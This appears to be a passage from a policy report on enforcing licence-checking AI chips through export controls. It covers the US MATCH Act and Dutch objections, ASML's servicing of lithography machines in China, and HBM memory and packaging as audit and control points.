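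Under the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), American officials would list the chipmaking tools that China cannot yet replace and ask the allies that make them to match US controls. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that ally's tools, by claiming jurisdiction over them directly, restricting the American parts inside them, or both. The bill would remove the 25 per cent allowance for American content, so a single controlled part would be enough to bring a tool under US rules.

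An ally could then get the American rules lifted by adopting controls with "the same practical effect". If Commerce concluded that the ally had later weakened those controls, it would have to restore the American rules within 60 days. This would formalise what happened with the 1970i and 1980i. The ally could keep its own law and officials, as long as their decisions matched what Washington wanted.

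The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in April, gives allies more time.

| | Senate bill | Baumgartner's text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| When the law expires | No expiry date | After five years |

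Both texts exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own and run, which would protect the South Korean plants from the new countrywide controls but not from BIS's annual decisions. Baumgartner's text also forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. This clause makes it harder for the Dutch to believe that the bill is only about security.

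The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April. Congressional leaders now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The version he endorsed keeps the 150-day deadline but softens the rules on servicing machines already in China. If the Senate's timetable became law on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027, or until 17 August with the full extension.

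### The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act

In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took his objections to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November his government objected much more bluntly. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", a complaint that Stanciuc explains is based on the principle that each country sets its own export rules. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said his main aim was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill. The next day ten lawmakers submitted a motion calling on the government to press the European Commission for a public rejection.

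Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Netherlands is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to block the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that he will also appeal directly to Congress. Sjoerdsma was preparing an urgent trip to Washington by 7 December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

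The Dutch also protested in 2023 and then adopted controls, so their objections alone do not prove that they would refuse this time. Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will formally ask Washington not to enforce it, which is a much milder step than ordering ASML to disobey. However, earlier controls came while ASML's Chinese sales were growing, whereas its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+. The government has also cited the national interest in explaining its objection to parliament, which makes a quiet compromise harder.

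The Dutch are open to export controls, but they prefer to judge sales case by case and coordinate voluntarily with other countries, according to IO+. Their dispute with Washington is largely over who decides, and a licence-enforcing chip would raise the same question about every Dutch data centre.

### Accepting a switch in their own chips

When an ally denies goods to China, its exporters lose sales. If it accepted a licence check, it would also risk losing the use of its own AI computing. South Korea has a great deal at stake as a buyer. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the country's government and companies. If accelerators like these required licences, a foreign licensor could eventually stop them from working by refusing to sign new ones.

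The laws that allies used against China would not be enough to require the check at home. Dutch export rules cover what leaves the EU, but the EU makes most technical rules for products sold inside it. A Dutch requirement for chips in Dutch data centres could conflict with single market rules, so the Netherlands would probably need EU legislation. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would each need a domestic rule, though a government could start with the chips it buys for itself.

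The United States might get the chips into allied data centres without allied governments' active help. If Nvidia, AMD and Google sold only licence-enforcing accelerators, buyers in Tokyo or Amsterdam would have few alternatives, and TSMC would almost certainly obey an American rule against making unlicensed ones. The allied governments would then only have to tolerate the check. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already tolerate a similar dependence in weapons, since all three fly the American F-35 fighter, which relies on software updates and spare parts from the United States. But an F-35 keeps working if an update fails to arrive, whereas a chip with a weekly licence would stop if the licence were not renewed. Even so, the dependence on the United States for the F-35 makes some people uneasy. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that one could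 "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning that users could break the manufacturer's software locks.

Allied support would depend heavily on the design. If BIS imposed the check only through export conditions, chips used in allied countries would have it and most chips used in the United States would not, which would be very hard to defend in Seoul or The Hague. Licences for individual devices would also let the US government stop an ally's chips during a trade dispute. Buterin's proposal would largely remove that threat because the same signatures would authorise every chip. The allies might accept his proposal, particularly if they held one of the keys, and reject individual licences, although both use nearly the same hardware.

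The United States might offer allies exemptions to win their consent, but exempt chips would add to the share of compute outside the regime. If exempt allies bought more than 10 per cent of new AI compute, a 90 per cent cut would be impossible even if China joined.

Judging by the record on China, the companies will probably obey American rules that threaten their access to American technology, and their governments will probably complain and then adopt something similar if they would lose little by doing so. But that record is poor evidence that the same governments would willingly let a foreign authority switch off their own computers. The outcome of the MATCH Act will show how they behave when they stand to lose a lot by denying goods to China, but they could give way on that and still refuse the licence check.

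A new Nvidia requirement may already be a more relevant test. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can track their processors for US government audits, as Faisal reports. Tracking is a much smaller demand than an off-switch, and this requirement comes from a supplier, not a government. Still, if allied governments object even to this, they are unlikely to accept a licence check.

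The United States could also test whether allies would follow by asking Japan or the Netherlands to run one publicly owned computing centre on licence-enforcing chips. It could first propose using only an American signing key, then propose adding a key held by the host government. A government that refused the first offer but accepted the second would be objecting to American control, which negotiators could address. If it refused both, a mandate would have to rely on American law and TSMC's compliance.

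## Servicing and disabling the machines that make chips

Chip factories that buy ASML's lithography machines still depend on the company for most spare parts, calibration and software. This gives the Dutch and American governments some influence over machines that have already been exported, including several hundred in China. They could stop ASML from servicing the machines, which would gradually disrupt a factory's production. If ASML can shut machines off remotely, the governments could also ask it to do so, which would have an immediate effect. Either threat might persuade a foundry to stop making accelerators without a licence check, but neither would show whether the foundry had complied.

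### What ASML does after the sale

A lithography machine copies each layer of a chip from a plate called a mask, printing the pattern repeatedly across the wafer. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and align each layer with the one below to within 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Parts of the laser and optics wear out, and a slight change in temperature can shift the pattern. Sensors and software correct many of these errors while the machine runs, but an engineer who replaces a part usually has to recalibrate the machine afterwards. Much of the skill this takes is hard to write down. An article in War on the Rocks describes it as hands-on experience that ASML and its suppliers have built up over decades of testing, production failures and debugging.

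ASML keeps engineers close to its customers around the clock. One in Arizona, by ASML's account, starts at seven in the morning by reading a report of the previous 12 hours' faults and repairs. Immersion machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site in China, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The machines also produce a stream of data that the chipmakers running them cannot see and that ASML uses to develop new models, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author claims 30 years in the trade.

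No public measurements show how quickly a factory's output would fall if ASML stopped servicing its machines. If Chinese factories stagger their six-monthly maintenance evenly, half the machines would miss a visit within three months and all of them within six. But a machine that has missed a visit may keep running for a long time. Its accuracy would probably decline first, which would affect the most advanced chips most.

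Chinese factories make these chips by multi-patterning, which uses an older machine to print a fine layer in several exposures that must line up. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a modern 7 nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers each need two to four exposures on a DUV machine, so small errors add up. If poor calibration raised the share of chips spoiled at each critical exposure from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, a factory would lose about 10 per cent of its output of a chip with 12 critical exposures, and 28 per cent for a chip with 36. If each critical exposure spoiled 2 per cent, the losses would be 21 and 50 per cent. A poorly maintained machine might therefore be useless for making accelerators but still good enough for car chips.

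Two Chinese memory makers have lost American service engineers. Fujian Jinhua lost them in late 2018, when its first factory was preparing for mass production, and the project stalled within months. YMTC was already producing in volume when it lost them in October 2022. It cut jobs and delayed its expansion, but it kept its factory running and later grew again with the help of more Chinese equipment. These cases suggest that an established factory copes with the loss much better than a new one. Neither case shows what happens without ASML, because the engineers mostly looked after machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers.

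### How much China and ASML depend on each other

China has 343 immersion DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, and 270 of them are ASML models that can make 7 nanometre chips, according to a count reported in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). @lithos_graphein gives a similar figure of about 350 and values them at over $25 billion. An older figure of 1,400 ASML machines in China includes equipment that only measures wafers.

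Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024, about 70 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold that year. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, blames such sales on rules that barred exports to particular Chinese companies but allowed them to others.

ASML also has a lot to lose. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion revenue from machines it had already sold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Total sales rose to €11.66 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said upgrades to installed machines had done surprisingly well, according to trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz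 im dritten Quartal* (2026).

These are worldwide figures and include EUV machines, which China doesn't have. China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's machine sales this year, down from 41 per cent in 2024. If its share of the service business is between those two figures, servicing China brings in roughly 6 to 12 per cent of ASML's revenue. Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cost 14 to 15 per cent, which is a little above that range. He may have assumed that customers who couldn't get repairs would also stop buying machines.

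### Withholding service

Current rules let ASML do basic maintenance in China but restrict upgrades that would significantly improve a machine's performance, according to *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* (Tom's Hardware). The MATCH Act would go much further. As introduced in April, it covered servicing, spare parts and software support for the DUV machines already in China, according to *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* (The Nightly). The version that Senator Tim Scott endorsed on 3 December would require an export licence for servicing instead of banning it.

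Washington may not need the bill to restrict servicing. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that existing US export rules could already do so. Since October 2022 Americans have needed permission to support advanced chip factories in China. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers when that rule came out, but most of its engineers are not American. Fedasiuk and Torres suggest trying diplomacy with the Dutch first, then using the foreign direct product rule to restrict the American parts and software that any engineer would need, such as the lasers in ASML's machines, which come from Cymer in California.

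The softer clause would suit a chip mandate better than the ban, which applies all the pressure at once and leaves the customer nothing to gain by cooperating. With export licences, BIS could approve repairs at a factory that put the licence check in its accelerators, refuse them at one that did not, and restore service if the second factory later added the check. Officials could also apply pressure quietly by leaving an application for a spare part unanswered. The factory's operator could not easily tell whether the delay was deliberate or due to a backlog, and the government could deny that it was deliberate.

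The pressure would build slowly, though, and the Chinese government could shield accelerator production from most of it. Fedasiuk and Torres give Huawei's target for 2026 as 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of processor silicon in its accelerators. If a wafer holds 80 such dies and only 20 per cent of them work, which is the lowest figure they give for SMIC's 5 nanometre process, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers a year. At 100 exposures a wafer, that is 10 million exposures. They calculate that one machine could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. At half that speed, about eight machines would be enough.

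A real factory would need more than eight machines, because it cannot schedule them perfectly and the memory beside each processor also needs lithography. Still, accelerators use a small part of the fleet. If the other machines began to fail, factories could strip them for parts and send their best engineers to the lines that make AI chips. The table shows how long factories could keep doing this if they started with 270 suitable machines and a fixed share failed permanently each year.

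| Machines that fail each year | Machines left after 2 years | Years until too few remain for 10 times Huawei's 2026 target | Years until too few remain for the 2026 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 173 | 5 | 16 |
| 50% | 68 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 80% | 11 | 0.7 | 2 |

Withholding service would therefore limit the growth of Chinese accelerator production long before it stopped production altogether. Even that limit would matter to a mandate, because the outside share depends on how fast unlicensed makers expand. But if Chinese engineers could keep annual losses near 20 per cent, the limit would take about five years to appear, unless poor accuracy ruined the chips sooner.

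### How Chinese factories could reply

Chinese factories have been preparing for a ban by using independent engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, expects them to succeed. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) reports that in November, at a forum with the US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg, he argued that the machines would keep running if ASML's engineers left, because others would soon take over the repairs. China would then keep its new skills even if the policy changed. Fouquet was defending a profitable business, so he had reason to deny to an American official that ASML could cripple China's factories. But the factories' preparations suggest that they also think independent servicing is possible, at least for some machines.

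@lithos_graphein worries that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, factories would let Chinese toolmakers take them apart and read their data. Factories that depend on ASML for repairs have a strong reason to refuse. Chiu, by contrast, argues that continued foreign servicing speeds up China's progress towards its own machines. Both could be right, because servicing keeps running the factories where Chinese engineers learn and test new tools, while the threat of losing it discourages them from copying ASML's. Which effect is larger depends on how much Chinese toolmakers have already learned from machines that ASML still services, and outsiders know little about that.

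China's most permanent response is to make its own immersion machines, but very few exist. Tom's Hardware reports plans for about five this year and 20 in 2027, and many of their critical parts come from Japan, so these machines could also run short of foreign parts. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. @lithos_graphein thinks it will take much longer, because even Nikon cannot get its immersion machines into advanced factories, though he considers them as good as ASML's.

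The timing in the UBS estimate would be a problem for a mandate. If governments ordered licence-enforcing chips today, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, based on CNAS's estimate of the engineering time. By then China might be producing its own immersion machines in volume, and ASML's service would be worth less to China each year.

### Switching machines off remotely

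In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post (*TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*) and TechCentral (2024) both carried the article. It relied on anonymous sources, two of whom said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The article also reported that the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

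Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made a weaker claim in public. He told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not operate TSMC's factories, because they rely on constant contact with other countries for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. On his account, withholding that support would stop the factories even if the machines had no hidden switch.

The remote shut-off in Bloomberg's report applies to EUV machines. China has none of these, so the report is no evidence that anyone can switch off the 343 DUV machines in China. Even if ASML's DUV machines could receive such a command, a factory that expected one could disconnect them from outside networks. The command would then work only if somebody brought it into the factory, perhaps hidden in a software update.

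ASML could get round this by making each machine require a new code every few months, as a licence-enforcing chip does. Nothing published suggests that its DUV machines work this way, and ASML could hardly add the feature to machines in China without the owners noticing.

A shut-off in Taiwan could quickly do enormous damage, because TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips and uses EUV for its most advanced ones. Chips already in data centres would keep running, but the supply of new ones would end over the following months as TSMC finished the wafers it could. If the world's AI compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, halting all production for that year would leave it about 62 per cent smaller than expected, but no smaller than it was at the start. The halt would also stop production of licensed chips and of most advanced phone and computer processors, so it is hard to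 imagine a government using it to enforce a rule about one feature of one kind of chip.

### Using the leverage for a chip mandate

A government could most easily threaten to withhold servicing from TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which need ASML's engineers every day. The threat is least needed there, because all three would probably obey an American rule against unlicensed accelerators anyway. It might still be useful if another government ordered a foundry to ignore the rule, because the foundry could show that it would lose the use of its machines if it obeyed the order.

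SMIC is the harder case because it could not agree to put licence checks in Huawei's chips unless Beijing approved. But if accelerators need only a small part of SMIC's machines, it could accept the checks in a small part of its output and keep service for all the machines that make its other chips. Whether Beijing would approve depends on how much it values AI chips that nobody else can disable. It seems to value them highly, since it has refused American accelerators. It would be more likely to agree if China held one of the signing keys and American chips carried the same check.

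Neither ASML nor a government could tell from the lithography machine whether SMIC was complying with the deal. The machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, and it records data such as alignment, exposure and the number of wafers. Inspectors would still need the audits of circuit patterns and finished chips that Petrie proposed, which could detect his security blocks but not a firmware check.

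Inspectors could also use ASML's records for a simpler task, counting exposures. The count would give them a rough upper limit on how many advanced wafers a factory could have made, which they could compare with its declared output. This would be valuable under an agreement like the MIRI draft, but only if ASML stayed in China. 凤凰网 lists this continuing knowledge of how the machines are running among the things ASML would lose by leaving.

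A government may therefore be able to withdraw service only once. After a year or two without ASML, a factory would have either closed or found other engineers and parts, and if it had found them, an offer to send ASML back would be worth much less. A remote shut-off would be even harder to repeat, since every buyer would demand proof that its machines had no such switch. If Congress uses the servicing clause now to slow China's chipmaking, it may have little left to offer or threaten when licence-enforcing chips are ready.

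ASML could answer the main technical question, because it knows how often parts fail, how fast accuracy drifts between visits and what happened to machines whose owners let their service contracts lapse. The Dutch government could ask for this information in confidence and publish the answer as a range. A research centre such as imec in Belgium could also run an older immersion machine for a year without ASML's engineers, parts or software, while independent engineers tried to keep it working. Withholding service would do very little to enforce a mandate if the machine still lined up multi-patterned layers accurately after a year, but even a short suspension would be a serious threat if it failed within a few months.

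The Dutch government could also ask ASML whether any DUV machine has a remote shut-off, and whether it works when the machine is disconnected. It would have good reason to keep the answer secret. Chinese engineers would look for the shut-off if they knew it existed, and knowing there was none would remove the doubt that may now deter them.

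## Memory and packaging as control points

Memory makers and packaging companies know more about which chips are being made than ASML, which cannot tell from a lithography machine what a factory is printing. This is because nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging they sell goes into AI accelerators, and a packager handles the finished module. A government could order these firms to supply HBM or packaging only for accelerators with an approved licence check. The order would be effective only if designers cannot do without HBM and cannot get HBM or advanced packaging from other suppliers.

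### Why an accelerator needs fast memory

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this limits the speed for a single user to the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights.

Nvidia's B300 accelerator can read 8 terabytes a second from its eight HBM stacks. Suppose it runs a model with 200 billion weights of half a byte each, or 100 gigabytes in all. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds per token, so the chip can generate at most 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes about 0.03 milliseconds, at two operations per weight and the chip's top speed of 13.5 quadrillion operations a second. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for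 the weights.

Slower memory lowers the limit in proportion. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, probably from memory similar to the LPDDR used in phones. Its limit for the same model is 16 tokens a second. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second would produce less than one token a second, even if the model fitted in its memory.

Operators waste less of the processor when they serve many users at once, because the chip can read the model's weights once for all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory. In an example from *FlashAccel* (2026), a 32-billion-weight model fills 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves room for only eight conversations of about 8,000 tokens each.

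An accelerator without HBM is still useful for work that depends less on memory bandwidth. Processing a prompt is one example, because the chip handles many tokens each time it reads the model's weights, and Huawei designed the 950PR for this work. Training also does a lot of arithmetic per read, but developers now train models partly on text the models generate, and bandwidth limits how fast they generate it. Small models also lose less from slow memory. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights with one user and found that an H100 reached only 27 per cent of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's much cheaper L4 reached 81 per cent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but used less than four times as much. A control on HBM therefore mainly affects large models that serve many people.

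### How companies make HBM

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM. The manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes into the wafer, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres. It then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that controls the stack. Solder bumps join the copper columns of each layer to the next.

One bad layer can ruin a stack. If 96 per cent of layers are good, about 72 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work, but if 84 per cent are good, only 25 per cent will. The gap between SK hynix and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is similar. SK hynix's yield is about 70 per cent on HBM3E, the generation in the B300, and CXMT's is 20 to 30 per cent, according to Reuters' sources in Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

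SK hynix, Samsung and Micron still share nearly all HBM revenue, but Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows that CXMT's share of all DRAM revenue rose from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. CXMT therefore already makes DRAM in quantity but has difficulty turning it into good HBM stacks. Export controls do little to stop it buying the machines for stacking. Epoch AI lists most equipment for cutting, aligning and bonding dies as uncontrolled, though the US restricts tools that fill the vertical holes in the dies.

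### Packaging is easier to copy

The packager places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of short wires, because an ordinary circuit board has no room for so many connections. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

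TrendForce puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, nearly twice the figure for the end of 2025. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's target as 125,000. TrendForce expects other packagers, including SPIL in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, to add 50,000 to 60,000, or between a quarter and a third of the total. Intel has a competing method called EMIB.

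Packaging requires no EUV machines, so a newcomer can enter for much less than a leading-edge foundry costs. China also has large, experienced packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. A mandate on packagers would bind most of the industry today, but buyers who wanted to avoid it would find a new packager sooner than a new foundry or HBM supplier.

### The US control on HBM

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricts stacks whose memory bandwidth density, or bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. Each stack in a B300 delivers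 1,000 gigabytes a second, so one covering 120 square millimetres would have a density of about 8. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because designers could otherwise have stayed under the threshold by using more, smaller stacks.

The foreign direct product rule extends the control to memory stacks made in South Korea. By default, BIS refuses export licences for buyers headquartered in China and grants them for foreign companies' plants there.

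The control exempts HBM already packaged with a processor if processing is the module's main function. BIS instead applies its accelerator rules to the whole module. This avoids regulating the same product twice, but a smuggler might be able to have HBM packaged beside a cheap processor that falls below the accelerator thresholds, ship the module legally and remove the memory in China.

Another clause of the same rule could matter more for licence-enforcing chips. It places the same controls on software keys that renew permission to use hardware as on software for that hardware. A chip's weekly authorisation closely resembles such a key, so BIS may already have some authority over authorisations sent abroad, even where it has no authority over a chip that arrived years ago.

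### How far the control has limited Chinese accelerators

The HBM export control limited Chinese companies very little at first, because they had time to prepare. They stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, according to Epoch AI. Companies did not have to comply until 31 December, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month. A chip mandate would encourage stockpiling on a larger scale, since buyers could buy chips without licence enforcement while the licence-enforcing ones were being designed.

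The shortage is now visible. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It estimates that about half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators use slower memory instead of HBM and only about a sixth use Chinese-made HBM. Sources told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise output and sometimes pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels. With memory costs rising, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September, as Popa also reports.

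The export control is probably the main cause of the shortage, but there would have been some shortage without it. The three big memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and American designers would have bid against Chinese ones for the same stacks. Chinese foundries might also have become the limit soon after memory did. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the tightest constraint through 2028 and treats its figures as upper limits in case that assumption is wrong.

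In October 2025 CXMT planned to start mass-producing HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in 2026 and to finish developing HBM3E in 2027, according to DIGITIMES. By late October 2026 it had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers and expected limited production within two months. That is ahead of schedule, but in tests the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

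Estimates of CXMT's current output conflict. Epoch AI cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November 2026. It also notes that Huawei does not name the source of the HBM it ships. That HBM could come from CXMT, a smaller Chinese firm, the stockpile or smugglers.

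Even on the higher figures, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, about when the first licence-enforcing chips could be ready.

### Memory makers and packagers as enforcers

The four largest American AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. The rest of those wafers went mostly into phones, computers and networking equipment. A foundry would therefore have to pick out the accelerators from thousands of other designs, while a memory maker can assume that almost every HBM order is for an accelerator.

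| | Foundry | HBM maker | Packager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main firms | TSMC | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor, Intel |
| Output used by the four designers | About 12% | Over 90% | 80% to over 90% |
| What the firm can check | Circuit patterns | Who is buying, and for which design | The finished module |
| Main weakness | Cannot see firmware | Cannot see the module | Easiest to replace |

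A packager could refuse to assemble a module that lacked an approved security component. This would suit a design with a separate security chip, such as the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues describe, because the packager has to mount that chip. It would also work for a check inside the main processor if the packager, or the company that tests its modules, could switch each module on and confirm that it runs with a valid licence but not with an expired one or none. A foundry working only from patterns cannot run this test. However, the designer could load different firmware after the module passes, so the rule would still need a signing key that nobody can replace.

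TSMC both makes and packages most accelerators, so a separate packaging rule would add a second inspection without binding another company. The rule would add more for processors that Samsung or Intel makes.

Memory makers could help control chips made by foundries outside the regime. They would sell HBM only for registered designs that had passed a laboratory test, and ship it directly to the named packager. SMIC might ignore an American rule about licence checks, but Huawei would still need memory for the processors that SMIC makes. The United States could offer to sell China HBM legally at the normal price if China's accelerators enforced licences. That would reverse the present policy of refusing such sales, and Beijing might decline, as it has declined American accelerators. The offer would also become less valuable each year as CXMT got better at making HBM.

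In principle, HBM could enforce licences itself. Nvidia is developing custom base dies that move some memory-control circuits from the processor into the memory stack, and such a die could withhold data until the processor proved it had a valid licence. But the three memory makers would have to design and secure this mechanism, and a failure would disable working accelerators.

### Counting accelerators by their memory

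Every accelerator with HBM needs a known number of stacks, so memory sales limit how many accelerators packagers can build. If memory makers sell *H* stacks in a year and each accelerator uses *k*, those stacks are enough for at most *H* ÷ *k* accelerators.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and use 52 per cent of the world's HBM. At eight stacks per accelerator, Nvidia needs about 47 million stacks, which implies a world total of roughly 91 million, enough for about 11 million such accelerators. The total is rough because the number of stacks varies among Nvidia's chips, and its share of memory may differ from its share of stacks.

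An auditor would get a tighter limit by checking each packager separately. Suppose a packager received 48 million stacks and declared 5 million eight-stack modules, which account for 40 million of them. The packager would have to show that the other 8 million were in its warehouse, in failed modules or on their way elsewhere, because they could otherwise be in a million undeclared accelerators.

US law already requires a small audit like this. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets American and allied companies send some slower stacks to packagers in China without an export licence. If the packager is not from the United States or a listed friendly country, it must return the finished modules, and the exporter must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the difference exceeds 1 per cent, the exporter must explain it before sending that packager or designer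 any more stacks.

A worldwide audit with a 1 per cent error could miss about 900,000 stacks, enough for 114,000 accelerators. Nvidia's 2026 accelerators are each equivalent to about 3.9 H100s on average, by Epoch AI's figures, so the missing ones would equal roughly 440,000 H100s. That is tolerable for a soft pause, because it is only about 1 per cent of the year's new compute. A ban on large training runs would need much more accurate accounting. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days takes 2,900 H100s, so the missing accelerators could carry out about 150 such runs at once. A cheat would need to divert only about 6,000 stacks, or one in every 15,000, to build enough accelerators for one run.

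Timing can also produce false alarms. HBM enters packaging at least eight weeks before the accelerator ships. If memory sales double every year, an auditor who compares memory sales with accelerator shipments for the same period will find about 11 per cent more stacks than the accelerators account for, even if everybody is honest. Failed modules are a harder problem, because a packager can report good ones as scrap. Inspectors could require the packager to keep the scrap, and memory makers could give each stack a serial number that the packager records against the module.

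Epoch AI already uses public data to compare chip sales with component supply, but the results are too rough for enforcement. One of its estimates has the four American designers using over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, while another has them using 80 to 85 per cent for much of the year. Officials with the companies' shipping records could make far more accurate estimates. But they would learn only how many accelerators existed, and would need the packager's test to find out how many of them enforced licences.

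### Building accelerators with less HBM

Designers have several ways to avoid a rule on HBM. They can use slower memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR, but would need five of those chips to match the bandwidth of one B300. They can also put fewer stacks beside each processor. Nvidia is considering versions of its future Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes, instead of the terabyte first reported, because memory is scarce. Manufacturers could then build more accelerators from the same number of stacks, so auditors would need to know the stack count of every new design.

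Software can also reduce the memory a model needs. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 raises the speed limit fourfold, about as much as two generations of Nvidia hardware did, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. This helps licensed and unlicensed chips alike, but it makes a small stock of unlicensed chips more useful during a pause.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that Cerebras and Groq, two American designers, tried filling their chips with SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so the 100-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need about 435 chips. Such a design avoids a memory rule but uses far more foundry wafers, so it is easier to control with a foundry rule. High-bandwidth flash, which *FlashAccel*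 proposes using alongside or in place of some HBM, would be harder to control. The US control describes HBM in terms of DRAM, so BIS might have to rewrite it to cover flash.

New HBM makers are the most serious threat to the rule, because their customers would give up little performance once yields were good. The three established makers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, so a commercial newcomer would struggle to compete. But China's CXMT has state support and customers who cannot legally buy from anyone else. If China made 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30 per cent of them for HBM, an assumption that Epoch AI calls optimistic, it would start about 18 times as many HBM wafers as it does now.

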